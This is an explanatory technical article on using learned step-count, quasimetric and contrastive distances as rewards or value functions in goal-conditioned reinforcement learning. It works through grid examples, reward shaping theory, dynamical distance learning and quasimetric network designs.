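# Learned temporal, quasimetric and contrastive distances as goal-reaching rewards

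## Reaching goals and counting steps

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a simulated robot improves its behaviour by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning adds a target to each task, a state of the world that the agent should bring about, often given as a picture. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. To make progress, the agent needs some measure of how far away the target is. In a growing body of research, agents learn this measure from experience, as the number of steps between two states or as the chance of getting from one to the other.

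These methods replace a hand-written reward with a learned distance. Temporal regression trains a network to predict the number of steps between two recorded states. Quasimetric learning restricts the network to functions that behave like shortest-path lengths. Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish states that followed a given state from states picked at random.

### States, rewards and values

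A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, for instance the position of a ball in a maze. An action moves the agent to a new state, with certainty in a deterministic environment and with some probability in a stochastic one. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. After every action the environment returns a reward, a single number, and training adjusts the policy to make the return as large as possible. The return is the sum of the coming rewards,

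r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones. At γ = 0.9 a reward loses a tenth of its weight with every step of delay. At γ = 1 the return is a plain sum.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and the action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following the policy. A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal g as input along with the state, as do its value functions V(s, g) and Q(s, a, g), so one network can serve every goal. A network that estimates Q(s, a, g) is called a critic.

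Many agents work from images instead of coordinates. An encoder network compresses each image into a latent state, a vector of numbers, and a world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A planner uses that model to search over action sequences. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) uses a version in which the agent encodes the current image and a picture of the goal, samples many candidate action sequences, predicts where each one ends with the world model, and scores each end point against the goal. The agent then executes only the first action of the best sequence and replans from a new image. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) uses typical settings taken from a published model, with 300 candidate sequences and 30 rounds of refinement, each concentrating the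 search around the best 30 sequences. The planner looks 25 environment steps ahead.

The score is usually a latent similarity cost, the plain distance between the predicted latent state and the goal's. This assumes that a state whose vector is closer to the goal's vector is also closer to the goal in the environment, as You, Tao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*.

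### A wall and a ledge

That assumption can easily fail. In a small grid seen from above, an agent moves one cell per step. Cells A and B are in the same row with one wall cell between them. The only door through the wall is three rows down, so the walk from A to B takes eight steps (three down, two through the doorway and three back up). Elsewhere, a ledge separates a high cell from the low cell next to it. Stepping off takes one step, and getting back up by a ramp takes six.

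| Pair | In the picture | Steps there | Steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, across the wall | one cell apart | 8 | 8 |
| High cell to low cell, at the ledge | neighbours | 1 | 6 |

A distance between pictures is small for both pairs, because the two images in each pair differ only in the position of one dot. It is also the same in both directions, because swapping the inputs does not change a squared difference. The step counts are 8 for the wall and 1 for the drop, and the climb takes six times as many steps as the drop. Mathematicians call a distance that can depend on direction a quasimetric. Singh found the same contrast in trained networks by comparing pairs of positions equally far apart in space in a two-room maze. The squared latent distance was 4% lower for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for pairs in the same room, whereas a network trained on step counts gave a distance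 24% higher for the pairs on opposite sides.

Straight-line distance is also a problem because it can increase on the way to the goal. The centres of A and B are 2 cells apart in a straight line, but on the walk through the door this distance climbs to 3.6 and does not fall below 2 until the seventh step. The step distance falls by one with every move, from 8 to 0.

### Learning from whole futures or from the next estimate

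A step count is a prediction about the future, like a value, and there are two basic ways to learn such predictions from experience. Monte Carlo estimation waits until the future has happened and moves the estimate towards what occurred. Temporal-difference learning moves it towards the next reward plus the learner's own next estimate:

- Monte Carlo: V(s) ← V(s) + α[G − V(s)]
- Temporal difference: V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

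Here G is the return that actually followed, s′ is the next state and α is a step size.

The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the Monte Carlo and temporal-difference rules with a drive home, during which the driver keeps predicting how many minutes are left. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a slow truck, the driver expects another 10. The trip ends 23 minutes after the highway exit. The Monte Carlo rule compares 15 with 23, an error of eight minutes that can be computed only once the driver is home. The temporal-difference rule compares 15 with 20, the 10 minutes spent plus the 10 still expected, so it can correct for a five-minute error while the driver is still behind the truck.

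For step distances, the choice also affects what the network learns. Monte Carlo regression on recorded trajectories yields the behavioural distance, the number of steps the data-collecting policy took. If that policy took 20 steps from A to B, the estimate is 20. Methods that combine temporal differences with a search for the best next action aim at the optimal distance, 8 in this example, which is what most goal-reaching agents need. However, their errors accumulate. *GTRL* (2026) explains that each update carries information back by only one step, so a goal T steps away needs on the order of T updates, about eight for A and B, and each inherits the error of the one before. Park and colleagues join two half-routes into a whole one, which at best reduces this to about log T rounds, or three for a route of eight steps.

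The optimal distance is in principle the better target. However, according to *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025), Monte Carlo methods often outperform temporal-difference methods, and it is unclear whether learning the wrong distance hurts performance more than compounding errors do.

### Why a reward at the goal gives no guidance

The simplest goal-reaching reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, which is hard to get wrong. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawback that the agent receives no reward until it arrives. Before the first success, every policy has the same return, zero, so there is no basis for favouring one over another. An agent at A that picks one of four directions at random at each step will take the eight-step route to B about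 once in 65,000 attempts.

Current benchmarks often give a reward of −1 per step and 0 at the goal. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* that maximising this return is the same as minimising the number of steps. This reward captures the objective well, but two failed attempts of equal length still score the same, however close either came to the goal.

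One remedy keeps the sparse reward and changes the goals. After a failed attempt, the learner picks a state the agent did reach and treats it as the goal, so every trajectory becomes an example of reaching some goal. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, showed that this relabelling works even when the reward requires an exact match between the current observation and the goal observation. They also randomly flipped some rewards in a simulated arm-reaching task to test which kind of reward error does more harm. The arm still learned when a very large share of its successes went unrewarded, but performance fell sharply as more failures were rewarded. This result counts against visual similarity in particular, because it mistakenly rewards an agent at A when its goal is B.

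*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that relabelling still needs a great deal of experience in complex environments, and that the other common remedy, a reward based on plain Euclidean or latent distance, tends to trap agents in local optima. A is one such local optimum. The remaining problem is to find a distance that decreases along routes the agent can take.

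### Four uses of a distance

People put a distance d(s, g) to work in four ways, and an error in d does different damage in each.

The most direct reward is −d(s, g), given at every step. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) describes this reward in LEXA, a 2021 agent. LEXA's distance network takes pairs of states from imagined rollouts and predicts how many steps lie between them, and the agent's reward is the negative of the prediction. Because these rewards add up, the walk from A to B totals −(7 + 6 + … + 0) = −28, although it is only 8 steps long. This is harmless when the distances are exact and the world is deterministic, since no route reduces the distance faster than the shortest one. When outcomes are random, the agent can prefer a slower action. Suppose one action always reaches the goal in 4 steps, while another reaches it in 1 step half the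 time and in 6 steps the other half. The second action is faster on average, at 3.5 steps, but its average summed distance is 7.5, against 6 for the first, so an agent with this reward should choose the first.

Using a wrong distance as the reward can produce a best policy that never reaches the goal. Suppose the reward is the negative straight-line distance to the goal. Standing still at A then incurs a penalty of 2 per step forever, while the detour incurs larger penalties at first and none after arrival. At γ = 0.9, the detour has the lower total discounted penalty, 13.7 against 20. At γ = 0.8, the detour's total is 10.6 against 10 for standing still, so the best policy is to stay at the wall.

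The distance can instead supply a shaping term, an extra reward, added to the task's own, for reducing the distance at each step. Careless shaping can reward the wrong behaviour. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalizing it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The same problem can occur on the ledge if the high cell is the goal and the episode continues after arrival. An agent that gains a point for every step closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away can repeatedly drop off the ledge and collect six points on the ramp.

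Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the condition that rules this out. Assign each state a potential Φ(s), which can be any function, and make the extra reward for moving from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Every policy that is best with the extra reward is then also best without it, and vice versa. The proof, as Klassen lays it out, starts from the Bellman equation, which says that the best achievable action value equals the expected reward plus the discounted best value of the next state:

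Q\*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)].

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation for Q\*, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, whose solution is Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, shaping doesn't change the ranking of actions. When γ = 1, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach a terminal state and that the potential be zero there.

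Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

Setting Φ(s) = −d(s, g) gives F = d(s, g) − γd(s′, g). At γ = 1 this is exactly the drop in distance, so gains and losses around any loop cancel. With a basic reward of −1 per step, every move along the route from A through the door then earns −1 + 1 = 0 and every move away earns −2, so the next reward alone identifies the right action. If γ is below 1 but is left out of F, the reward becomes the plain drop d(s, g) − d(s′, g). Apart from a constant, its discounted sum is the same as that of a reward of −(1 − γ)d(s′, g) at every step, which is the summed reward again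 with a smaller weight.

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the optimal policy, but it guarantees little about how the agent behaves while learning. Straight-line distance is as valid a potential as the step count, yet it penalizes the agent by 1.6 over the first three steps from A towards the door. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial action values are higher by Φ(s). The shaped learner's behaviour during learning therefore depends on how good those initial values are. If they are too low, reaching the goal for the first time can take time exponential in the number of states and actions.

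Several recent methods reward progress without using the 1999 form. *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a network on pairs of video frames and uses its estimate of the signed distance between adjacent frames as the reward, plus a bonus for success. These estimates need not sum to zero around a loop, so the guarantee does not apply. *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) scores each stretch of k recorded steps by the drop in distance minus k, and gives higher-scoring stretches more weight in training. Five steps along the route from A score 5 − 5 = 0, the best possible score if the distance is exact, while five steps of wandering that end one step closer score 1 − 5 = −4.

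A third option is to treat the distance as the value function itself. If the reward is −1 per step until arrival and γ = 1, then, as Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, note, the best achievable value is minus the length of the shortest path, here −8. If the agent instead earns a single 1 on arrival, with γ below 1, Park and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment

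V\*(s, g) = γ^d\*(s, g),

where d\* is the optimal distance. At γ = 0.9 that is 0.43 from A to B, 0.9 down the ledge and 0.53 back up. An agent with the exact function needs no further reward, since it can simply take the action after which the value is highest. But the scale flattens with distance. Goals 50 and 51 steps away differ by about 0.0005, so a small error in the network can swamp the difference between a good move and a bad one.

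The same kind of function can also be interpreted as the discounted probability of being at the goal in the future. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) explains that trajectories end at the goal when the function counts steps, but continue past it when the function represents this probability. Contrastive methods start from the probability interpretation.

Finally, a planner can minimize the distance. It evaluates the distance only at the end of each imagined action sequence, and only the ranking of the sequences matters, so d, 2d and d² all lead to the same plan. With straight-line distance, no sequence of six steps or fewer from A ends nearer to B than A already is, so a planner that looks six steps ahead gains nothing by leaving. A longer horizon would reveal the door, but Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that it also enlarges the search and compounds the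 world model's prediction errors. With the step distance, looking one step ahead is enough.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) replaced latent distance with a learned critic as the planner's score in a two-room maze. With the critic, most of the planning algorithms it compared had nearly perfect success rates when planning 25 steps ahead, even though their search rules and amounts of computation were very different.

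## Predicting the number of steps between two states

A recorded trajectory provides step counts without any labeling. If an agent was at A at step 5 and at B at step 25, the trip took 20 steps. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, estimated path lengths with temporal-difference updates, and her algorithm outperformed ordinary Q-learning, the standard temporal-difference method for action values, in a synthetic environment with random outcomes. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, instead trained a network directly on the recorded counts. *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a similar predictor and also used it to decide when the agent had reached its goal.

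Hartikainen and colleagues define the dynamical distance d^π(s, s′) as the expected number of steps policy π takes to get from s to s′, given that it visits both in the same episode. The average excludes episodes in which π never gets from s to s′, which causes problems later.

### The training loop

Dynamical distance learning repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for an episode of T steps and store the trajectory.
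2. Draw two moments i ≤ j from a recent trajectory and train the distance network to predict the gap j − i.
3. Choose a goal g among the states the agent has recently visited.
4. Train the policy with −d(s, g) as the reward at every step.

The loss in the second step is an ordinary squared error,

L = ½ E[(d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))²],

with i drawn uniformly from the episode and j uniformly from the part after i. An episode of 200 steps, the length on the real robot described below, contains about 20,000 such pairs. In an S-shaped maze the learned distances followed the walls and closely matched the true ones.

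The distance is specific to one policy, so the network has to train on that policy's recent experience (on-policy data). Hartikainen and colleagues kept the latest 10,000 to 100,000 steps for this training, depending on the task. The policy learns with the soft actor-critic algorithm, which can also reuse older experience.

Regression learns only the behavioural distance, but alternating it with policy training can still lead to the optimal distance. Suppose the current policy takes 20 steps from A to B because it wanders for 15 steps before reaching the cell beside the door, which is 5 steps from B. The network then learns a distance of 20 for A and 5 for the cell beside the door. With −d as the reward, the policy gets a much higher total reward by reaching that cell in 3 steps than in 15, so it learns to walk straight down. The next trajectories take 8 steps, and the estimate for A falls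 to 8. Hartikainen and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment no such round increases any distance, and that if a round leaves every distance unchanged, the policy has found the shortest paths. The proof assumes exact distances and a policy trained to convergence in every round, whereas the practical algorithm alternates between training the distance network and the policy for a short time each.

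Finite episodes bias the labels toward zero, because the data from step i of a T-step episode cannot contain a trip longer than T − i steps. Suppose episodes last 20 steps, and the policy gets from A to B in 8 steps half the time and in 30 steps the other half. Only the 8-step trips produce a pair, so the network learns 8, although the true average is 19. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge this bias but did not find it a major limitation, because it shrinks for short distances. It is largest for distant goals, though, where an agent most needs guidance.

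An attempt that ended too early still shows that the trip takes longer than the time observed. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) uses this information by estimating arrival times with survival analysis, the branch of statistics for events that may not have happened by the end of the observation. In the example, half of the attempts would then count as "more than 20 steps" instead of being ignored.

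### Ten choices to turn a valve

The main test used a real robot hand with nine joints, which had to turn a valve by 180 degrees. In the harder version, the only input was images of 32 × 32 pixels. Every 10,000 steps, a person looked at the final images of the ten latest attempts and at the previous goal, and typed the number of the image closest to the desired result. That image became the new goal, so nobody had to write a reward function.

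With ten such choices, all made in the first four hours, the hand solved the task in eight hours. It performed about as well as both soft actor-critic with a hand-designed reward that measured progress and VICE, a method that learns a reward from examples of the finished task. For VICE, however, someone had to turn the valve to the right position and supply 20 photographs.

The person chooses goals the hand has already reached because the learned distance is reliable only near states in the training data. This also helps exploration, because the policy travels to the known goal as fast as it can and then acts at random for the last tenth of the episode. Most of the random exploration therefore happens at the edge of what the hand can do, and the person can pick a slightly better picture next time.

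In a simulated version of the valve task, Hartikainen and colleagues replaced parts of the method one at a time:

| What the policy follows | Learning from joint and valve positions | Learning from images |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distance, summed over the episode | succeeds | succeeds |
| Learned distance, minimised greedily | fails | fails |
| Distance trained with temporal differences | fails | fails |
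| −1 per step until the goal, with relabelled goals | succeeds | fails |

The last row shows that a sparse reward can work when the goal is a few numbers but not when it is an image. Temporal differences failed on only a single task, so that result is harder to generalise. Tian, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Visual Planning with Self-Supervised Functional Distances*, later did use Q-learning to train image distances, on recordings of a robot arm moving at random. A policy taken directly from the Q-function was not useful, but a planner that used the same function to score predicted futures outperformed planners with earlier cost functions by at least 50% on every task. Shah, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *ViNG*, found little difference between the two kinds of training on recordings from an outdoor robot.

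Hartikainen and colleagues also compared their method, dynamical distance learning, with a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues that learns a reward function from human comparisons. In simulation, a hopper, a cheetah and an ant had to run, and a double pendulum had to stay upright. A program stood in for the human and picked the state furthest along in the desired direction. Dynamical distance learning used 100 choices for each running task and one for the pendulum, which starts at the goal. The older method used 750 choices. Dynamical distance learning was faster and ended with higher scores on every task except the hopper, although the ant run had not finished when the paper was submitted.

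The gap in human effort is smaller than the ratio of 100 choices to 750. Each choice in the new method was among five states and conveyed at most 2.3 bits, while each choice in the older method was between two clips and conveyed at most 1 bit, so the totals are at most about 232 and 750 bits. The older method also used an on-policy learning algorithm that needs more experience, so part of the difference in speed does not come from using distances. Running doesn't fit the goal-reaching setup well because it has no final state, so the experiment treated it as reaching the furthest point possible within an episode.

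The loop can run without a human if the agent always takes as its goal the recently visited state with the largest estimated distance from the start. Simulated robots trained this way learned to run, and the pendulum learned to balance, because they could reach states many steps from the start only by not falling. The running robots travelled further than those trained with DIAYN, a method that rewards a variety of behaviours. Hartikainen and colleagues concede that measuring distance travelled favours their approach.

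### The risky path

Hartikainen and colleagues give a small example where the distance is badly misleading. One route from the start passes through a single intermediate state, from which the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into a state it can never leave. The other route passes through two intermediate states and always reaches the goal, in 3 steps.

Every recorded trip that reached the goal by the risky route took 2 steps, so the regression gives that route a distance of 2, whatever its probability of success p. An agent that always moves to reduce the distance takes this route even at p = 0.01, and fails 99 times out of 100.

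In *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Akella (2023) calculated how much this mistake can lower the value in a slightly shorter version, where the risky action reaches the goal in 1 step with probability p and the safe one always takes 2. With a reward of −1 per step away from the goal, the value of the risky action is −(1 − γp)/(1 − γ) and the value of the safe action is −(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, these are −90.1 and −1.99. The learned distances are 1 for the risky action and 2 for the safe one, so choosing the shorter distance gives a value about 88 lower, and this gap grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

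The same condition breaks the triangle inequality, which shortest-path lengths always satisfy. Akella describes a process that moves from a start state to a halfway state with probability p, and otherwise takes a 3-step route that always reaches the goal. From the halfway state, it moves to the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into a trap. At p = 0.5, the distance is 1 from the start to the halfway state and 1 from the halfway state to the goal, but 2.67 from the start to the goal, because most successful trips take the longer route.

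Hartikainen and colleagues respond by not using the distance greedily. Their policy minimises the sum of distances over all the states it visits, so a risky action becomes expensive if it leads somewhere far from the goal. In an appendix they derive that this amounts to minimising

E[Σ γᵗ(t + 1)·1(not at the goal at step t)],

in which later steps away from the goal weigh more, so that a rare but very long failure should outweigh a small saving.

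The derivation does not quite support the conclusion. It replaces the distance that the network learns, an average over successful trips, with an average over all trips. It also sets the cost to zero at the goal and in terminal states, which include the dead end. As written, at γ = 1 the risky route then costs 1 + 2 = 3 and the safe route 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, for every value of p. The argument would work if the dead end instead cost 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.9, the risky route would then cost about 1,003 and the safe one 5.9.

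With the learned distance, the outcome depends on x, the network's output for the distance from the dead end to the goal. No trajectory ever goes from one to the other, so this pair never appears in the loss and x is an extrapolation. If the episode continues after the failure and γ = 0.99, the agent prefers the safe route when (1 − p)x is more than about 0.02. For p = 0.9, x only has to exceed 0.2 steps, which almost any ordinary output would. The remedy fails if the dead end looks like the goal and the network gives it a distance near zero. This might happen with a camera above a table and a block that has just dropped over the edge next to its target. The remedy also fails if the episode ends at the dead end, since no further penalty then accumulates.

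The experiments could not test the remedy against random outcomes, because all the simulated environments were deterministic. The greedy version failed even in these, and Hartikainen and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why. One likely reason, which Akella suggests, is that the policy itself acts partly at random, so a short route past a hazard can still fail. In three simulated robot-arm tasks, he used a regressed distance in place of the critic. It solved the easiest task, moving the gripper to a point, but neither of the two that required pushing a block, which can fall off the table. His alternative, which estimates the probability of being at the goal after each number of steps, solved all three.

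Akella points out two obstacles to adding failed attempts to the regression. A finite number of attempts can never show that a state is unreachable, and even if we knew it was, the correct label would be infinity.

### What later methods kept and dropped

Later methods still use the gap between two moments in one trajectory as a training label, and *TimeRewarder* does so even with videos that contain no actions. The 2021 agent LEXA also keeps the regression, with the gap k divided by a horizon H as its target, according to *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling*. Because its rollouts are imagined, LEXA can generate fresh on-policy data without taking additional steps in the environment.

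*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (2021), which introduced LEXA, compared it with dynamical distance learning. LEXA made progress on tasks in a simulated kitchen, where the older method made none. The two agents differ in much more than the distance, for example in how they explore. In a narrower comparison, LEXA did better in the kitchen with step distances than with cosine similarity between latent states. Success in the kitchen can depend on something as small as a light switch.

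Many later methods replaced regression with classification, dividing the possible gaps into bins and training the network to pick the right one. Prakash, Mohsenin and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Goal Generation Using Dynamical Distance Learning*, made the bins wider for longer gaps. For example, the first bin might hold only a gap of 1, and the last might hold gaps of 21 to 50. This balanced the training data and gave better results than bins of equal width. They used the distance to choose practice goals of suitable difficulty and left the reward sparse.

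Using a classifier over binned distances does not remove the bias toward risky routes. Its probabilities add up to 1 over the possible arrival times, so none is left for never arriving. Akella shows that regression is equivalent, in the limit, to training such a classifier and taking the mean of its bins. In his tests, the classifier did even worse than regression and solved none of the three tasks.

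The need for on-policy data was the main limitation that Hartikainen and colleagues named, and several later methods dropped it in favour of offline data. This removes the mechanism that shortened the distances, because no better trajectories arrive. Hejna, Gao and Sadigh (2023), in *Distance Weighted Supervised Learning for Offline Interaction Data*, therefore estimate the whole distribution of gaps between two states and take a soft minimum instead of the mean,

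d(s, g) = −α log E[e^(−k/α)],

where k is the gap and a smaller α brings the result closer to the true minimum. If half of the recorded trips from A to B took 8 steps and half took 20, the mean is 14, while the soft minimum at α = 1 is 8.7. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on those that reduced the distance most. It did better than plain imitation on 23 of 27 datasets.

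Hejna and colleagues assume a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, taking a minimum makes the distance estimate even more optimistic. For example, an action that reaches the goal in 1 step 10% of the time and in 60 steps otherwise takes 54 steps on average. Its soft minimum at α = 1 is 3.3, so it would rank above an action that always takes 4 steps.

Offline data also made it harder to ignore pairs of states that no trajectory connects. Shah and colleagues trained on 40 hours of recordings from a wheeled robot, and arranged old camera images in a graph whose edges were predicted step counts. Building the graph required comparing images from different trajectories, and a network trained only on pairs from the same trajectory did this poorly. They added pairs from different trajectories and labelled them all with the maximum distance, 50 steps. The robot then reached goals more than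 40 metres away, which none of the competing methods did. The label can be wrong, because two trajectories may pass through the same place on different days.

Tian and colleagues had the same problem with Q-learning. When they trained only on goals that the arm had reached, the network underestimated the distance to unreachable ones. Random pairs of images were too easy as counterexamples because the arm was in a different place in each image, so they chose pairs in which the arm had nearly the same pose. The network then had to use the positions of the objects.

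*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) keeps the regression on step counts but no longer uses the distance as a reward. In one example, two actions both take 200 steps when they succeed, but the first succeeds 90% of the time and the second 10%. The learned distance is the same for both, although at γ = 0.999 and with a limit of 1,000 steps, the expected discounted waiting time is 226 steps for the first and 587 for the second. In their experiments, a policy that followed the distance alone did not learn at all.

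Instead, the distance organises the vectors inside the critic, which has separate outputs for when the agent will arrive, if ever, and how long it will stay. In the hardest of four mazes for a simulated ant, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the number of steps the agent needed. Adding the distance training to the method of Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues more than doubled its average score over training in that maze. Bohlinger and Peters also push unconnected pairs at least about 1,000 steps apart. Some of those pairs are closer than that, so the distances can overstate the remaining steps. This matters little here because the policy does not act on the distances.

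Learning to predict step counts still requires trajectories in which something relevant changes. In simulated arm tasks where the goal is the position of an object, the object rarely moves, so few pairs of states show any progress. Both *ChronoSRL* and the method it extends failed on these tasks, while contrastive methods did not.

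## Distances with a direction: quasimetrics and the networks that represent them

A regression network can output any number for any pair of states, so its distances may be inconsistent with one another. In the grid with the wall, the cell D beside the door is 3 steps from A, and B is 5 steps from D. A network may get both of these distances right and still estimate 20 steps from A to B because the recorded trips between them were indirect, even though going through D takes only 8.

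A quasimetric is a distance without such contradictions. For all states x, y and z it satisfies

- d(x, x) = 0,
- d(x, y) ≥ 0,
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality.

Unlike an ordinary metric, a quasimetric need not be symmetric, so it can represent both the 1 step down the ledge and the 6 steps back up. It can also be infinite where no route exists.

### Why the best routes obey the inequality

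Let d\*(s, g) be the average number of steps the best policy needs to get from s to g. The triangle inequality for A, D and B follows in four steps:

1. Follow the best policy for reaching D from A. This takes d\*(A, D) steps on average.
2. On arrival, switch to the best policy for reaching B. How the agent got to D has no effect on what happens next, so this takes d\*(D, B) steps on average.
3. Together the two legs are one way of getting from A to B, and if the agent passes through B early, it saves steps.
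4. The best policy for reaching B is at least as fast as any other, so d\*(A, B) ≤ d\*(A, D) + d\*(D, B).

None of this requires a deterministic environment. The regressed distances in Akella's example broke the triangle inequality because they averaged over successful trips only. *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves a version for discounted returns in tasks that continue after the agent reaches the goal. In such tasks, a state can have a nonzero distance to itself, because an agent that cannot stay there must leave and come back. The paper shows that a quasimetric can still represent these values if each state has a separate copy that serves as the goal.

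A distance can satisfy the triangle inequality and still be a poor guide. *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) studies the smallest number of steps in which an agent has any chance of getting from one state to another. This distance is also a quasimetric, but it ignores how likely each move is to succeed, so it favours the risky route in Hartikainen and colleagues' example, as their regression does.

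Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that, for a given set of states, the optimal goal-conditioned value functions of all possible environments are exactly the negated quasimetrics. The argument above shows that every such value function is a negated quasimetric. Conversely, any quasimetric d defines an environment in which the agent can jump from any state s to any state s′ with reward −d(s, s′). By the triangle inequality, no series of jumps from s to a goal g has a higher total reward than the direct jump, so the optimal value is −d(s, g).

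Restricting a network to quasimetrics therefore rules out only functions that could not be optimal in any environment. In the theorem, each transition can have its own cost. If every step costs 1 and the environment is deterministic, the true distances are whole numbers and form a much smaller set. With a single fixed goal, the optimal values can be any function of the state, so there is no quasimetric structure to use.

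The theorem covers only optimal values. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample for other policies, with three states in a ring, where the agent can either stay or move to the next state. Suppose the policy moves on from state 1 when the goal is state 2, and from state 2 when the goal is state 3, but stays at state 1 forever when the goal is state 3. The distances from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are then both 1, but the distance from 1 to 3 is infinite, which violates the triangle inequality. A half-trained policy can easily behave like this. It may take 3 steps from A to D and 5 from D to B, yet 20 from A to B, because nothing forces it to use what it can do for one goal when it pursues another.

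### Building the inequality into a network

*On the Learning and Learnability of Quasimetrics* (Wang and Isola, 2022) proves that a common class of learning algorithms, including ordinary unconstrained networks, can fail to learn a quasimetric consistent with the training data. Penalising violations of the quasimetric constraints during training can discourage them without ruling them out.

The alternative is to split the network into an encoder f, which turns each state into a latent vector, and a fixed formula that computes the distance between two vectors. If the formula is a quasimetric on vectors, then d(f(s), f(g)) is a quasimetric on states for any encoder. The learned distances can still be inaccurate, but they always satisfy the triangle inequality, because it holds for any three vectors, including f(A), f(D) and f(B).

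The simplest formula of this kind gives each state one number, like a height, and counts only upward movement: d(u, v) = max(0, v − u). It satisfies the triangle inequality because going through a third height never reduces the total climb.

Interval Quasimetric Embeddings extend this idea to many numbers. Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, arrange each latent vector as a table with k rows. For one row with entries u₁, u₂, … at the start and v₁, v₂, … at the goal, the distance is the total length covered by the intervals

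[u₁, max(u₁, v₁)], [u₂, max(u₂, v₂)], …

Overlapping stretches count only once. Take u = (0, 2) and v = (3, 4). The intervals are [0, 3] and [2, 4], which together cover [0, 4], so the distance from u to v is 4. From v to u, the intervals are [3, 3] and [4, 4], which have no length, so the distance is 0.

The triangle inequality holds because the intervals for a trip from u to v through a third vector w cover everything that the intervals for the direct trip cover. If v₁ is above u₁, any point between them lies either between u₁ and w₁ or between w₁ and v₁, wherever w₁ is.

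One version then adds up the rows to get a single distance. Another, called maxmean, takes α times the largest row plus (1 − α) times the average row, where α, between 0 and 1, is the formula's only trainable number.

The maxmean version can represent every quasimetric on a finite set of states exactly, as long as all distances are finite. One way is to give each state a row for every possible goal, containing the negative of its distance to that goal. For the ledge, the high cell becomes (0, −1) and the low cell (−6, 0), with one number per row. The two rows contribute 0 and 1 going down, and 6 and 0 going up. With α = 1 the distance is the largest contribution, so the network outputs 1 for going down and 6 for going up. This works in general because the goal's own row contributes exactly the true distance and, by the triangle inequality, no other row contributes more.

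Using one row per state is impractical for camera images, so the encoder must learn a more compact representation. Wang and Isola prove that the maxmean version can approximate any continuous distance on a closed and bounded set of states to any accuracy if the latent vector is long enough. The summed version has a weaker guarantee, with an error that can grow with the number of states.

### Other designs

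Metric Residual Networks, which Liu and colleagues introduced, add a symmetric and an asymmetric part:

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ + maxᵢ max(0, hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(y)),

where φ and h are learned functions. On the ledge, φ could put the two cells 1 apart and h could give the low cell 5 and the high cell 0. The drop then costs 1 + 0 = 1 and the climb 1 + 5 = 6. This design can also approximate any continuous quasimetric on a closed and bounded set, and the proof needs only the asymmetric part. Liu and colleagues included the symmetric part to speed up learning. In their tests it learned faster alone than the asymmetric part did, though neither matched the combination.

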